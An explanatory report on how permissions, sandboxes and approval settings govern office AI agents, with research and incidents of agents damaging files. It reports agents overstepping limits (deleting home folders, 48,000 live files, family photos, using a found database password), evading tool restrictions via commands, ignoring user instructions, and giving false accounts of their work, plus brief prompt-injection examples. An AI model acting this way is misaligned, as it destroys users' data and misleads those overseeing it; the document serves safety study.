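# Permissions and human oversight for AI agents that handle ordinary users' files, documents and business accounts

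## What these agents do and where their permissions come from

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools that read or change things outside the conversation. For example, an agent with access to a messy folder can move the files itself, while a chatbot can only advise the user on tidying it. Programmers had such agents first, and during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google brought them into their general products, where an agent can sort documents, fill in spreadsheets, send email and act in the business accounts linked to it. According to *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's help page for its office agent, the impact when something goes wrong depends almost entirely on what the agent can read and what it may do.

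### One request, step by step

A four-person firm might have 1,200 badly named files in a shared cloud folder and 300 supplier invoices that nobody has entered in the accounting software. The owner could type one sentence asking an agent to sort the files, enter the invoices, and email the suppliers about any discrepancies.

The model first plans its steps: list the folder's contents, choose subfolders, move the files, open each invoice, find the supplier, date and amount, compare the amount with the order, create an entry, and write to the supplier if the amounts differ. Some products then ask the user to accept the planned steps before any of them runs, which is called plan approval. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* gives an example from Android phones, where the user reviews the plan and types a further instruction to change it.

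The agent then makes tool calls. Each is a request to run one specific operation, such as moving a file or sending an email. The model produces only text. Software around it reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. At one call per item, the firm's job takes 1,200 calls to move files, 300 to open invoices and 300 to create entries, a total of 1,800 before the first email goes out. The agent may also write a short script that moves all 1,200 files with a single command. This is faster, but anyone supervising must then judge code instead of a list of moves.

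An agent needs a read tool, which only fetches information, to open an invoice. To move the invoice or enter its amount in the accounts, it needs a write tool, which changes something. Anthropic also counts running a command and clicking on the screen as writing. A connector links the agent to an outside service, such as email, cloud storage or accounting software, and lets it act there. If the accounting software has no connector, the agent may fall back on computer use, operating the computer through screenshots, clicks and typing.

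The firm can undo some results more easily than others. It can recover a deleted file if it has a restore point, which is a saved copy of an earlier state of its files or records. Once a supplier has read an email, the firm cannot unsend it and needs a compensating action, which is a later action that offsets an effect the firm cannot erase, such as a correction email or a refund. If the agent enters 1,540 where the invoice has 1,450, the firm may never notice. This is a silent error, a mistake that produces a plausible result and no warning.

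### Four layers of permission

Whether a tool call takes effect depends on the model's own judgment, the product's permission settings, the operating system, and the rights the user has granted in the outside account. Different people control these layers, and some actions pass through only two or three of them.

Suppose a supplier has billed for twelve boxes, but the order was for ten. The agent can email the supplier only if the model requests it, and training influences whether it does. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude to refuse malicious instructions even when they look authoritative or urgent. Users can't inspect the effects of this training as they would a setting, and Anthropic warns that an attack could still succeed.

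The product's settings come next, and they may require a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one action before it runs. The strictest option in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* is a prompt before every read or change. Looser settings let the agent read without asking, or take "low-risk" actions as well, and the loosest allows everything the app supports. OpenAI says that actions such as sending an email, deleting a record, changing sharing settings or making a purchase may need additional review. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the browser version of Gemini, Google's assistant, "aims to ask" before it sends messages or modifies data.

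Asking the user to approve each of the firm's 1,800 operations would soon cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them, nearly all harmless. The user can instead let an automated reviewer, a separate model, allow or block the agent's actions. OpenAI offers one for eligible requests in Codex, its programming agent. The names of settings can mislead. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, an agent in "Ask for approval" mode edits files in its current workspace and runs routine commands without a prompt, and asks only before it uses the internet or leaves that workspace.

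The operating system controls which files and programs any software on the computer may touch, regardless of what the model requests. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a design, then being tested, in which Windows can give each agent its own account, separate from the person's, and ask for consent before that account opens the person's main folders. A sandbox is an isolated environment that also limits which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach. Anthropic runs Cowork's code on its own servers, in a temporary sandbox that cannot reach the user's home or office network. But as Anthropic points out, isolation limits where the code runs, not what the agent can do through linked accounts and folders. The email about the twelve boxes goes from Anthropic's servers through a connector, without involving the operating system on the owner's laptop.

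When the owner links an outside account such as a mailbox, the email provider shows a sign-in page and a list of requested rights. Each item is typically an OAuth scope, a named bundle of rights that a user grants an application over an online account. Reading mail may be one scope and sending it another. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT requests the Google scopes its enabled actions need, and that Google Workspace then checks whether the application is approved for them. If the owner never granted the right to send mail, the email won't be sent, even if the model requested it and the owner clicked "Allow".

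The product's settings are separate from the account's rights, though people easily confuse them. Changing a permission in ChatGPT does not revoke access that the user has already granted to an outside account; for that, OpenAI tells users to disconnect the account. An owner who switches to "Always ask" therefore changes when the agent asks, but the agent stays connected to the mailbox. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that the data a company's agent can reach also depends on permissions in the source system, the app's scopes, and the connectors and actions that an administrator has switched on.

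Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which says an agent should hold only the access its current task needs. Microsoft's version adds that an agent must never have more rights than the user who started it, and that its rights should be specific and expire. A firm's bookkeeping agent, for example, needs to read invoices and create entries. It doesn't need to delete suppliers or change who can see the books, although the owner, whose account it uses, can probably do both.

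Computer use bypasses much of this structure. An agent that clicks through a web page where the owner is already signed in needs no connector or scope, and it has whatever rights the owner has there. Cowork asks before the agent uses each application. After that, Anthropic warns, the agent works on the screen without a sandbox, and the folder limits and the usual prompt before a permanent deletion do not apply.

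### The products in late 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026 and offers it on its paid plans. In September it began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chat for individual subscribers (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*), and large companies followed in October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). Users now type into the same box whether they want a quick answer or 1,200 files moved. Cowork tasks run in the cloud and reach the user's computer through a desktop app.

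OpenAI introduced its counterpart, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026 in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*. It can work on a project for hours, and on a desktop computer it can use local files and programs. It also runs without anyone present. A task can start on a schedule or, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, when a new message arrives in Gmail, so an email from a stranger may start a task.

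Microsoft built its containment into Windows by giving agents separate accounts. As of December 2025, these accounts were a preview for volunteer testers and were off by default. An agent named Copilot Actions used them to click, type and scroll in a person's programs.

Google's equivalent, Tasks in Gemini, started out as Gemini Spark. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced on 17 November that it was free in six countries and had closer links to Google's office programs. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, reported that Google extended it to 184 more markets two weeks later, but not yet to Europe. It handles calendars, bookings and purchases, and can telephone businesses. A separate Gemini agent for companies works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365. It was in private preview in October, according to Sood (2026),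 in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*.

People can also install their own agent, such as the open-source OpenClaw. Its second major version changed the installation process, browser interface and security features (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026). Simpler installation presumably brings in people who have no administrator to choose safe settings for them.

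The best usage figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations over three weeks in May. Business processes and operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets and merging scattered updates into one report, made up 33.4% of sessions, and writing and other content 16.4%. Software development made up 8.7%, and document processing, the category closest to reading invoices, 4.1%. The sample was capped, so these shares don't show how many people use the product, and Anthropic sorted the sessions by type of work, not by the person's job. OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly users of Codex in July, over 1 million of whom used it for work outside software development, though some of them may well be programmers using it for administrative tasks. Still,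 both companies' figures suggest that the kind of office work the four-person firm needs is now an ordinary use of these products.

### Where harm comes from

The request itself can lead to harm. "Sort the files" might or might not include deleting duplicates, and an agent that interprets the request reasonably can still dismantle a filing system that only one colleague understood. The owner might also name the wrong folder, and the agent would then reorganize files that should have been left alone.

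Problems can start with the agent. Some are plain errors, such as entering an invoice under the wrong supplier. Some are overreach, where the agent takes an action the user did not authorise while carrying out a harmless request; some papers call this overeager behaviour. For example, if a business owner asks only for invoice entries and emails, an agent overreaches when it finds a new bank account number on an invoice and updates the supplier's record to match.

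An outsider can also cause harm through prompt injection, which means planting text in a document, email or web page to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent summarising emails, one of which contains an order to transfer $1000. Google describes planted text that could make an agent post private information from a person's email on a public website. According to Anthropic, such an attack works only if the agent both reads material from outside the sources the user trusts and can take actions that would hurt the user. The firm's job meets both conditions, because the agent reads 300 documents written by other companies and has write access to the books.

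Some safeguards work against only some of these problems. A clearer request helps with ambiguity but does nothing about a forged invoice. Narrow access helps in every case, because an agent with no right to change bank details cannot change them, whatever prompted the attempt. The cause may be hard to establish afterwards, since a wrong account number in the supplier's record could come from a misreading, overreach or planted text.

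Inexperience makes all of this worse, because the user is often the last check. Anthropic advises people not to expect to validate every command, and to watch for unexpected patterns, such as files or websites they never mentioned. The advice is sensible, but users can follow it only if they know what to expect. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a command that deleted "$HOME", which a newcomer would hardly recognise as the folder that holds all of a Mac user's personal files. Synced folders are also risky, because a folder that looks local may be shared with colleagues, and deleting a file there deletes it for everybody. People also mistake syncing for a backup, but it copies mistakes too. Even a real backup of the files may hold nothing from an online accounting service.

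The evidence on how much knowledge helps is only indirect. Anthropic studied seven months of sessions with Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and found that people who knew more about the subject at hand succeeded more often, though intermediate users came fairly close to experts. This evidence is indirect because the sessions involved coding and the expertise was in the subject matter. A bookkeeper who has never typed a command may be more likely than a programmer to notice a wrong invoice total, but much less likely to see what a script will do to the shared folder.

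### Who answers for the agent's actions

On its safety page for Cowork, Anthropic tells users, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude". This includes messages sent, purchases, data accessed or modified, scheduled tasks that ran unattended, and anything done through computer use. Anthropic makes no exception for prompt injection, although it concedes on the same page that its defences can fail.

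OpenAI and Google say less about this in their help pages, but they leave the user with the same decisions. OpenAI tells customers that they choose what ChatGPT Work can access and when it needs their approval, and Google says its browser safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks. Microsoft asks people to understand the security implications before they switch agents on. It also wants Windows to keep an agent's actions distinguishable from the user's own, which would at least let the firm's owner show a colleague whether the user or the agent emptied the folder. A supplier who receives an email wrongly accusing them of overcharging has no agreement with any of these companies about it, and will complain to the firm.

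## How agents damage files and accounts in ordinary use

An agent can do serious damage while carrying out a harmless request, with no attacker involved. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some documents. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. He returned to a message in which Claude admitted the mistake, according to Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*. He recovered the files from the syncing service Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported. Baude described the incident on X because he thought other users should know about it. Карпенко (2026) quotes his post in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его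 подставила нейросеть Claude*.

Software often edits a document by writing a new version and removing the old one, so an agent may well delete files during a job that the user thinks of as editing, such as renumbering pages. It is unclear whether this happened to Baude's notes.

### What people report

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. It excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most reports concern programming agents such as Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61), and 205 of the 290 come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults.

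The researchers measured harm in 207 of the reports. In 158 of these somebody suffered damage, and in the other 49 somebody demonstrated a working attack. The remaining 83 reports describe flaws that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. Each share below excludes reports that didn't give the relevant detail.

| What happened | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Agent overwrote or altered files | 44% |
| Agent deleted files | 39% |
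| Agent leaked passwords or other secrets | 17% |
| Harm reached outside the project folder | 42% |
| User noticed at once | 83% |
| User noticed later | 10% |
| User never noticed | 8% |
| Recovery was easy | 31% |
| Recovery took substantial effort | 29% |
| Some or all of the data was lost for good | 40% |

Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, and it is harder to notice because the file is still there under its old name. Agents emptied files to zero bytes, or replaced real content with placeholders or generated data. If an agent replaced the four-person firm's supplier prices with generated data, the owner would find a spreadsheet of plausible numbers in the right folder and might not realize they were false.

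The project folder is the folder where the user starts the agent. Harm outside it affected system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). Agents often have good reasons to work outside the project folder, since programs keep their settings elsewhere on the computer. While installing an add-on, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost every server configuration and login token in it.

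The 83% who noticed at once offer little reassurance, because people can only report damage they have seen. The 8% of cases in which the victim never noticed come from security researchers, typically ones who showed that an agent could silently send out passwords. An office worker whose spreadsheet changed without their knowledge would not appear in the data.

Claude's confession to Baude was also unusual. In the reports that describe the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent said "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. An agent's final message that all went well is therefore weak evidence that the files are intact.

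### "Clean up" read as "delete"

In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov gave Claude Cowork permission to delete temporary Office files, but it ran commands that deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs. The story rests on his own account, which Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* summarises.

The usual ways of recovering deleted files did not work for him. The agent had used terminal commands, which delete files directly, so nothing was in the Trash. iCloud had already synced the deletion, and he had no backup in Time Machine, the backup program that comes with a Mac. Apple's support staff finally pointed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. He was still within that period, so he was able to restore tens of thousands of items.

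An agent asked to tidy up has to guess from names, dates and contents which files are rubbish. It may not know, as a colleague would, that the folder called "old" contains last year's signed contracts. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 cases. For example, it deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. In 50 cases it understood the task but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

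In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of damage with five files. Two were project files, a readme and some notes. Two were rubbish, a scratch file and a hidden file that Macs create automatically. The fifth, ".env.old", looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the passwords for a live database. The researchers casually asked four agents to clean up. A careful agent would remove the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Each agent spared a different set of files, and three of the four destroyed the passwords. In one run, Claude Code deleted all five files.

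In that run, the agent also removed the rubbish, as the user had asked, so anyone who checked only whether the folder was tidy would have approved the result.

Labels don't reliably protect files from agents. In another of their tests, a folder named "legacy" contained a readme marked "do not delete" and a database file that the company had to keep for compliance reasons. The agent OpenHands, running the model GLM-4.6, treated the folder as temporary leftovers and deleted it, including the readme. Such a label is only text for the model to consider, and the operating system does not enforce it.

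*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for innocent wordings that lead agents to cause harm. The researchers began with ordinary computer tasks, such as managing files or working across several office programs. A language model reworded each request slightly, and an agent carried it out. If no harm resulted, the model reworded the request again, up to ten times. A further check removed wordings that were unrealistic or explicitly asked for the harm.

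Each attempt in the search started from one reworded request and one harm it might plausibly cause. Claude 4.5 Haiku acted harmfully in as many as 72.5% of attempts on operating-system tasks and 60.8% on tasks involving several programs. The same tasks had caused no harm in five runs each with their original wording. These percentages measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ordinary requests go wrong. Human reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the cases they checked, usually because the behaviour wasn't really harmful or the reworded request came close to asking for it.

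One wording that repeatedly led to harm was a vague request to "clean up" once the main task was done. Agents deleted the workspace or the source files, when the safe reading was to remove only the temporary files that the task had produced. Another was a request to make sure the user would not be "blocked by permissions" in future, to which an agent might respond by letting anybody on the computer change the files. In both cases the user had left out something that most people would take for granted. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably preserve data, or limit access to what is necessary, when the user doesn't ask them to.

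They also repeated 152 of the successful wordings five times each with Haiku, and harm occurred in 57.6% of the runs. The same wording therefore caused harm in some runs but not in others. A user who gets a good result from a clean-up request once has learned fairly little about what will happen the next time.

### How often agents overreach in tests

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios like the one with five files and ran them about 7,500 times, using four programming agents and six models. A run counts as overreach if the agent changes anything that the request did not explicitly or implicitly authorise, or if it reads, without authorisation, a place the researchers had listed in advance as sensitive, such as where passwords are stored. Each scenario contains traps, which are specific forbidden actions that a program can detect afterwards, such as deleting a particular file. The researchers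 included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted reckless one.

To test how much it matters to tell an agent its limits, the researchers wrote two versions of the request in each of 76 scenarios. The versions were identical except that one included a paragraph on what the user consented to. Removing that paragraph had a large effect when Claude Code was the agent.

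| Model running in Claude Code | Overreach with limits stated | Overreach without |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect nearly disappeared in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the folder contents, the style of the request and other features also varied. GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios whose request set no limits and 11.8% of those whose request stated them, a gap of 2.6 points that could easily be chance. The larger effect came from 76 scenarios that the researchers had chosen by hand for a pilot, and they treat it as an upper bound. Stating the limits takes one sentence and probably reduces overreach somewhat, but it is unlikely to eliminate it.

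The choice of product made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others did. Qu and colleagues attribute its low rate to stopping to ask whether to continue, which would mean that the software around the model matters more than the model. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers had switched off confirmation prompts in every product, including OpenHands.

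A product with a better overall score can also do worse on the tasks that matter to a particular user. In a repeat of the experiment, Gemini CLI overreached in 36% of runs of the 25 clean-up scenarios, OpenHands in 20%, Codex CLI in 9.3% and Claude Code in 8%. OpenHands did worse than Claude Code here, although it did much better overall. There were so few scenarios, and the mix of models differed between products, so this ranking may not be reliable either.

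These rates do not carry over directly to office work, because every scenario contained a trap and no person was there to refuse a deletion. The automatic scoring was also somewhat strict. It flagged 25 of 50 sampled runs, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those flags.

### A wrong path

An agent can interpret a request correctly and still put the wrong path (the written address of a file or folder) in a command. In 27 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent identified the right action but used the tool incorrectly.

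One of those agents had to delete a file whose name was a single tilde, "~". On Macs and Linux computers, that character is also shorthand for the user's home folder. The agent didn't mark the tilde as a literal file name, so its command deleted the home folder. In another case, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

The same mistake is easy to make with office folders, because people put spaces in the names. Suppose a firm has a folder called "Invoices" and a temporary one called "Invoices copy". If an agent tells the computer to delete the temporary folder but leaves out the quotation marks around its name, many systems treat the name as two items, "Invoices" and "copy", and delete the real invoices.

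Newer models still cause this kind of damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home folder for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error, then explained, "Sorry, typo". A variable collision caused a different incident, which the same outlet covers in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In a collision like this, two parts of a script use the same name, or variable, to store the paths of different folders, so a command meant for one folder can run on the other. Anthropic's software had automatically switched to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the incident, which may have contributed.

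A clearer request would not have helped in any of these cases, since the agent was already working toward what the user wanted. The user might also have missed the error in a permission prompt, because the harmful command differs from the safe one by only a character or two.

### A folder link that leads out of the test copy

Having an agent work on a copy is sensible, but it doesn't protect the originals if the copy contains links to them. *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026) describes how a developer lost about 48,000 files this way in September 2026. He was repairing software that analyses old stock-option prices, and had told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

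He had divided the repair into eleven tasks, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment he called the mirror, which contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that looks and opens like a folder but points to another location on the computer. These junctions pointed to his live files.

The agent began by clearing out the old mirror, which contained Windows junctions, or pointers to other folders. To remove a junction safely, a program deletes the pointer and leaves the destination folder alone. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent failed to recognise the junctions and treated them as real folders, so it deleted the files in the folders they pointed to. It removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. Some 7,300 of these were due for deletion anyway, but the other 48,218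 were live files.

The developer also lost the earlier versions of his files. He had saved them with Git, a program that keeps its records in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The agent then told him to stop and read its message, which said that it had broken something.

Over 1,400 people replied to his Reddit post within five days, and many blamed him for keeping no copy on another machine. That criticism is partly fair, but he had told the agent to leave the originals alone, and nothing in ten consecutive tasks had given him reason to doubt that it would. An office worker who has never heard of a junction could create the same risk, for instance by making a test copy of a folder that contains links to shared folders. Whether the agent follows such a link depends on the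 command it chooses.

### Renaming that overwrites

Renaming a file can destroy another one, because a folder can hold only one file with a given name. When a person renames a file by hand and the name is already in use, the desktop usually offers a choice between replacing the existing file and keeping both. If an agent renames the file with a command in a script, the command may replace the existing file without warning.

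Suppose the firm's owner asks the agent to name the 300 invoices by supplier and month. One supplier, Harlow, billed twice in March, so both of its invoices should be called "Harlow March". The agent renames the first, then gives the second the same name, which overwrites the first. The folder now holds 299 neatly named invoices, and no error has appeared.

Swapping two files' names is also risky. If someone mislabelled two contracts and asks the agent to exchange their names, renaming contract A to "B" first destroys the original B. The program has to give one contract a temporary name, rename the other, and then give the first its new name. Zhong and colleagues had to build this precaution into their experimental file system, which holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

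An agent that renames files one at a time might notice a name clash when it rechecks the folder. If it instead runs a script that renames all 300 at once, the damage is done before the agent or the owner sees any result.

### An instruction that drops out of a long session

Users often give an agent instructions at the start, such as to ask before deleting anything or to show them each email before sending it. In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the agent failed to follow an instruction like this.

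In 38 of the 56 cases, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in the text it was working from. One agent wrote that it became absorbed in solving the problem and would "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28 cases, some of them also among the 38, the instruction was no longer in that text. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long job produces a lot, because the result of every tool call is added to the record. When the record gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. If the summary keeps the task but leaves out a condition attached to it, the model carries on without seeing that condition again.

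The firm's owner might begin with the instruction "ask me before you write to any supplier". Sorting the files and entering the invoices might then take 1,800 tool calls, and the software may compact the record several times during that work. The agent emails suppliers last, so the instruction has to survive every compaction before it applies. The agent may have followed it perfectly in a short trial the day before.

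A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it cannot by itself follow one that is no longer in the text it receives. Important conditions therefore belong in settings that software enforces.

### Damage in databases and mailboxes

The same mistakes do more harm in an online account, where other people depend on the data and the local Trash can't restore it. Qu and colleagues cite two cases from software companies. In 2025 an agent from Replit, a programming service, destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment task. In 2026 an agent running in the programming tool Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS and its backup, which was stored on the same volume. A firm that keeps its accounting records and their only exported copy in the same account has a similar weakness.

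Agents can also damage mailboxes. The newsletter *guardrails and workflows* links to a PCMag report that an AI agent accidentally deleted the emails of a security researcher at Meta, so expertise evidently doesn't always prevent such accidents.

Agents can also reach accounts that the user never meant to include. In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios the user asks the agent to put a service onto a test server. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, searched the record of previously typed commands, found a database password there, copied it into a settings file and completed the job. The user would have seen only that the task succeeded. In an office the equivalent might be a spreadsheet of logins that somebody left in the shared folder, which an agent could use to get past a sign-in page on a supplier's website. (Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports on file damage.)

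### Why existing safeguards did not prevent the damage

Most of the products in these reports had some protection against this kind of harm. Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to all 290 reports, often more than one per report. The product around the model, which is supposed to contain the model's mistakes, was a cause in 218, the model's behaviour in 168, and the user's handling of approvals in 105.

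In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction by typing a command. Products commonly limit their built-in tools for reading, writing and deleting files, but those limits don't apply to the command line. An agent that cannot delete a file with the built-in tool can often delete it with a one-line command. It can do this without intending to evade the restriction, because agents are useful for trying another method when one fails.

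Users sometimes turned off protections themselves. One Cursor user switched off delete protection because it blocked the agent from clearing out duplicate files. That left it off for every other task, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 reports, nobody reviewed the action because the user had approved such actions in advance, in many cases through a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode", which lets the agent run everything without asking. In 31 reports, the user was asked to approve the command but could not tell what it would do to the files.

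### What the incidents cannot show

We can't tell from these reports how often agents cause damage per task, because nobody posts about the tasks that went well. Anthropic's usage study alone covered 1.2 million Cowork sessions from three weeks, while the 290 reports come from every product over two years. Dividing one number by the other would not give a valid rate, because the reports are mostly about programming agents, most people who lose a file never write about it publicly, and some don't know they have lost one.

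Report counts are also a poor basis for comparing products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Codex in 61, but the difference may reflect how many people use each, how long each has been available, or where their users go to complain. News coverage is even less representative, because journalists are more likely to cover a professor's lost lectures and an agent's abject apology than two invoices that became one.

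The missing rate matters because office jobs involve so many steps. Suppose that one tool call in 10,000 did some damage, independently of the others. The firm's 1,800 calls would then have about a 16% chance of doing damage at least once. At one in a million, the chance would be below 0.2%, and the owner could reasonably leave the agent unsupervised. The published evidence doesn't settle which rate is closer to the truth. Real errors are also not independent, since a single bad script can spoil all 1,200 files at once.

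The companies that run these products could better estimate how often agents cause damage, because they have records of ordinary sessions as well as disastrous ones. But a log that shows an agent renamed a file or changed an amount doesn't show whether the user wanted the change. Often only the user can tell, and only after looking at the result.

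## Choosing the folders and programs an agent can reach

A folder grant is a user's permission for an agent to work in a particular folder. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project folder in 42% of the reports they could assess, and a narrow grant might have prevented it. In the other 58%, the agent damaged files in the folder where it was supposed to be working, so protecting those files requires keeping a copy.

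### The working folder, step by step

Anthropic suggests giving the agent a dedicated working folder and backing up important files. The steps below follow that advice. Backups need to be made before the agent starts, since a later copy may already contain its mistakes.

1. Make a new, empty folder on the computer's own disk, outside any synced or shared folder. Granting an existing folder such as Documents also grants everything that has piled up there over the years. The cost is one more place to look for files.
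2. Copy in only what the task needs. If the agent overwrites a copy, the original survives. The user has to work out in advance what the task needs, though, and an agent without the order list can't compare invoices with orders. The copy also goes out of date as soon as a colleague edits the original.
3. Grant that folder alone. Granting the folder above it brings back everything the first two steps left out. The agent may stop to request more access, and the user then has to decide whether the request makes sense.
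4. Keep the originals and backups where the agent can't write. A backup inside the granted folder is just more files for a bad command to delete. An external disk that the user unplugs is the safest place, but it takes effort to keep up to date.
5. Check the results, move them out and remove the access. Otherwise a later task can reach whatever the folder holds by then. Some Cowork permissions have proved impossible to revoke, so it is worth emptying the folder too. The cost is granting access again next time.

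A stricter option is to upload copies instead of granting access to a folder. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work on the web or a phone cannot directly access files on the user's computer. Uploading copies suits 300 invoices better than 1,200 files that need to be moved. Anthropic warns that when a Cowork cloud session ends, working files that Claude hasn't handed back are not kept.

Anthropic also advises against granting access to sensitive files such as financial documents, which, taken literally, would include the firm's invoices. A reasonable compromise is to copy the invoices for the agent and leave out the payroll records stored beside them. The agent still reads the invoices, though, and in Cowork it does so on Anthropic's servers.

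### How three products draw the boundary

In Claude Cowork, the user chooses which folders to connect. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Claude can read and write files only in those folders and must get explicit permission before permanently deleting any file. This requirement applies only to permanent deletion, so a user who has chosen automatic approval may get no warning when Claude overwrites a spreadsheet with wrong figures.

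Cowork reaches connected folders through its desktop app, so closing the app cuts a session off from the computer. This is a quick way to stop an agent that is going wrong. While the app is open, a session can use the connected folders even if the owner is following it from a phone.

ChatGPT's desktop app works in a workspace, which is the folder or project the user opens. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes two separate controls. The sandbox sets the technical limits, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. The limits also apply to any program the agent starts, so the agent can't get around a restriction on its built-in tools by running a command.

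OpenAI explains that in the automatic review mode, a reviewing model handles requests to go beyond the limits on what ChatGPT can access, but the limits do not change. "Full access" removes them, so ChatGPT can edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval.

The default mode also allows more reading than its description suggests. According to the app, ChatGPT "can read and edit files in its workspace", which could easily lead a user to conclude that it can't read anything else. But Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that Codex by default can read files almost anywhere and write only in the workspace, with no internet access. ChatGPT in the desktop app uses the same permission settings, so a working folder stops the agent from changing a payroll file outside that folder, but probably not from reading it. OpenAI's *Permissions*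 includes a sample Codex profile that blocks most reading outside the workspace. The feature is in beta, and setting it up requires editing a configuration file, which few office workers will do.

Windows' separate agent accounts give users much coarser control over folders. Microsoft groups six personal folders together: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user picks "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for the whole group. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* points out that users can't grant access to Documents alone. Setting up a working folder inside Documents therefore doesn't limit the agent's access, because the agent gets the rest of Documents as well.

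The firm may be able to avoid this by putting its copies in a folder that is open to all signed-in users, such as the computer's public profile, because agent accounts can reach those folders too. It could then choose "Never allow" for the six personal folders, although everyone who uses that computer could open the copies. "Never allow" does not cover public folders, so agents can still reach any files the firm already keeps there. Microsoft last updated these details in December 2025, so the settings may have changed.

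| | Cowork | ChatGPT desktop app, default mode | Windows agent account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user grants | Individual folders | The open workspace | Six personal folders together |
| Reading elsewhere | No | Almost anywhere | Folders open to all users |
| Writing elsewhere | No | After approval | Folders open to all users, if their settings allow it |
| Clicking and typing on screen | Can go beyond the granted folders | Can go beyond the workspace | Runs under the agent's own account |

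### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox allows destructive changes as well as sensible ones inside a folder where the agent may write. In OpenAI's permission profiles, "write" access covers creating, editing, renaming and deleting files. On Windows, Wiesen's sandbox is explicitly given the right to delete in the workspace. An agent could therefore delete everything in the folder while staying within the sandbox's limits.

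Designers can stop an agent from changing parts of its workspace. Codex keeps a few subfolders read-only, including the one where Git stores earlier versions of a project. An office product could do the same with a subfolder called "Originals", so that the agent could read a supplier's invoice but not alter it. Codex already allows such a rule in the profiles in its configuration file.

Files can also do harm after they leave the sandbox. OpenAI advises treating shared folders as sensitive, because other people or programs may later run files the agent wrote there without the sandbox's limits. In an office, such a file might be a spreadsheet with a macro, a small program that runs when a colleague opens the spreadsheet.

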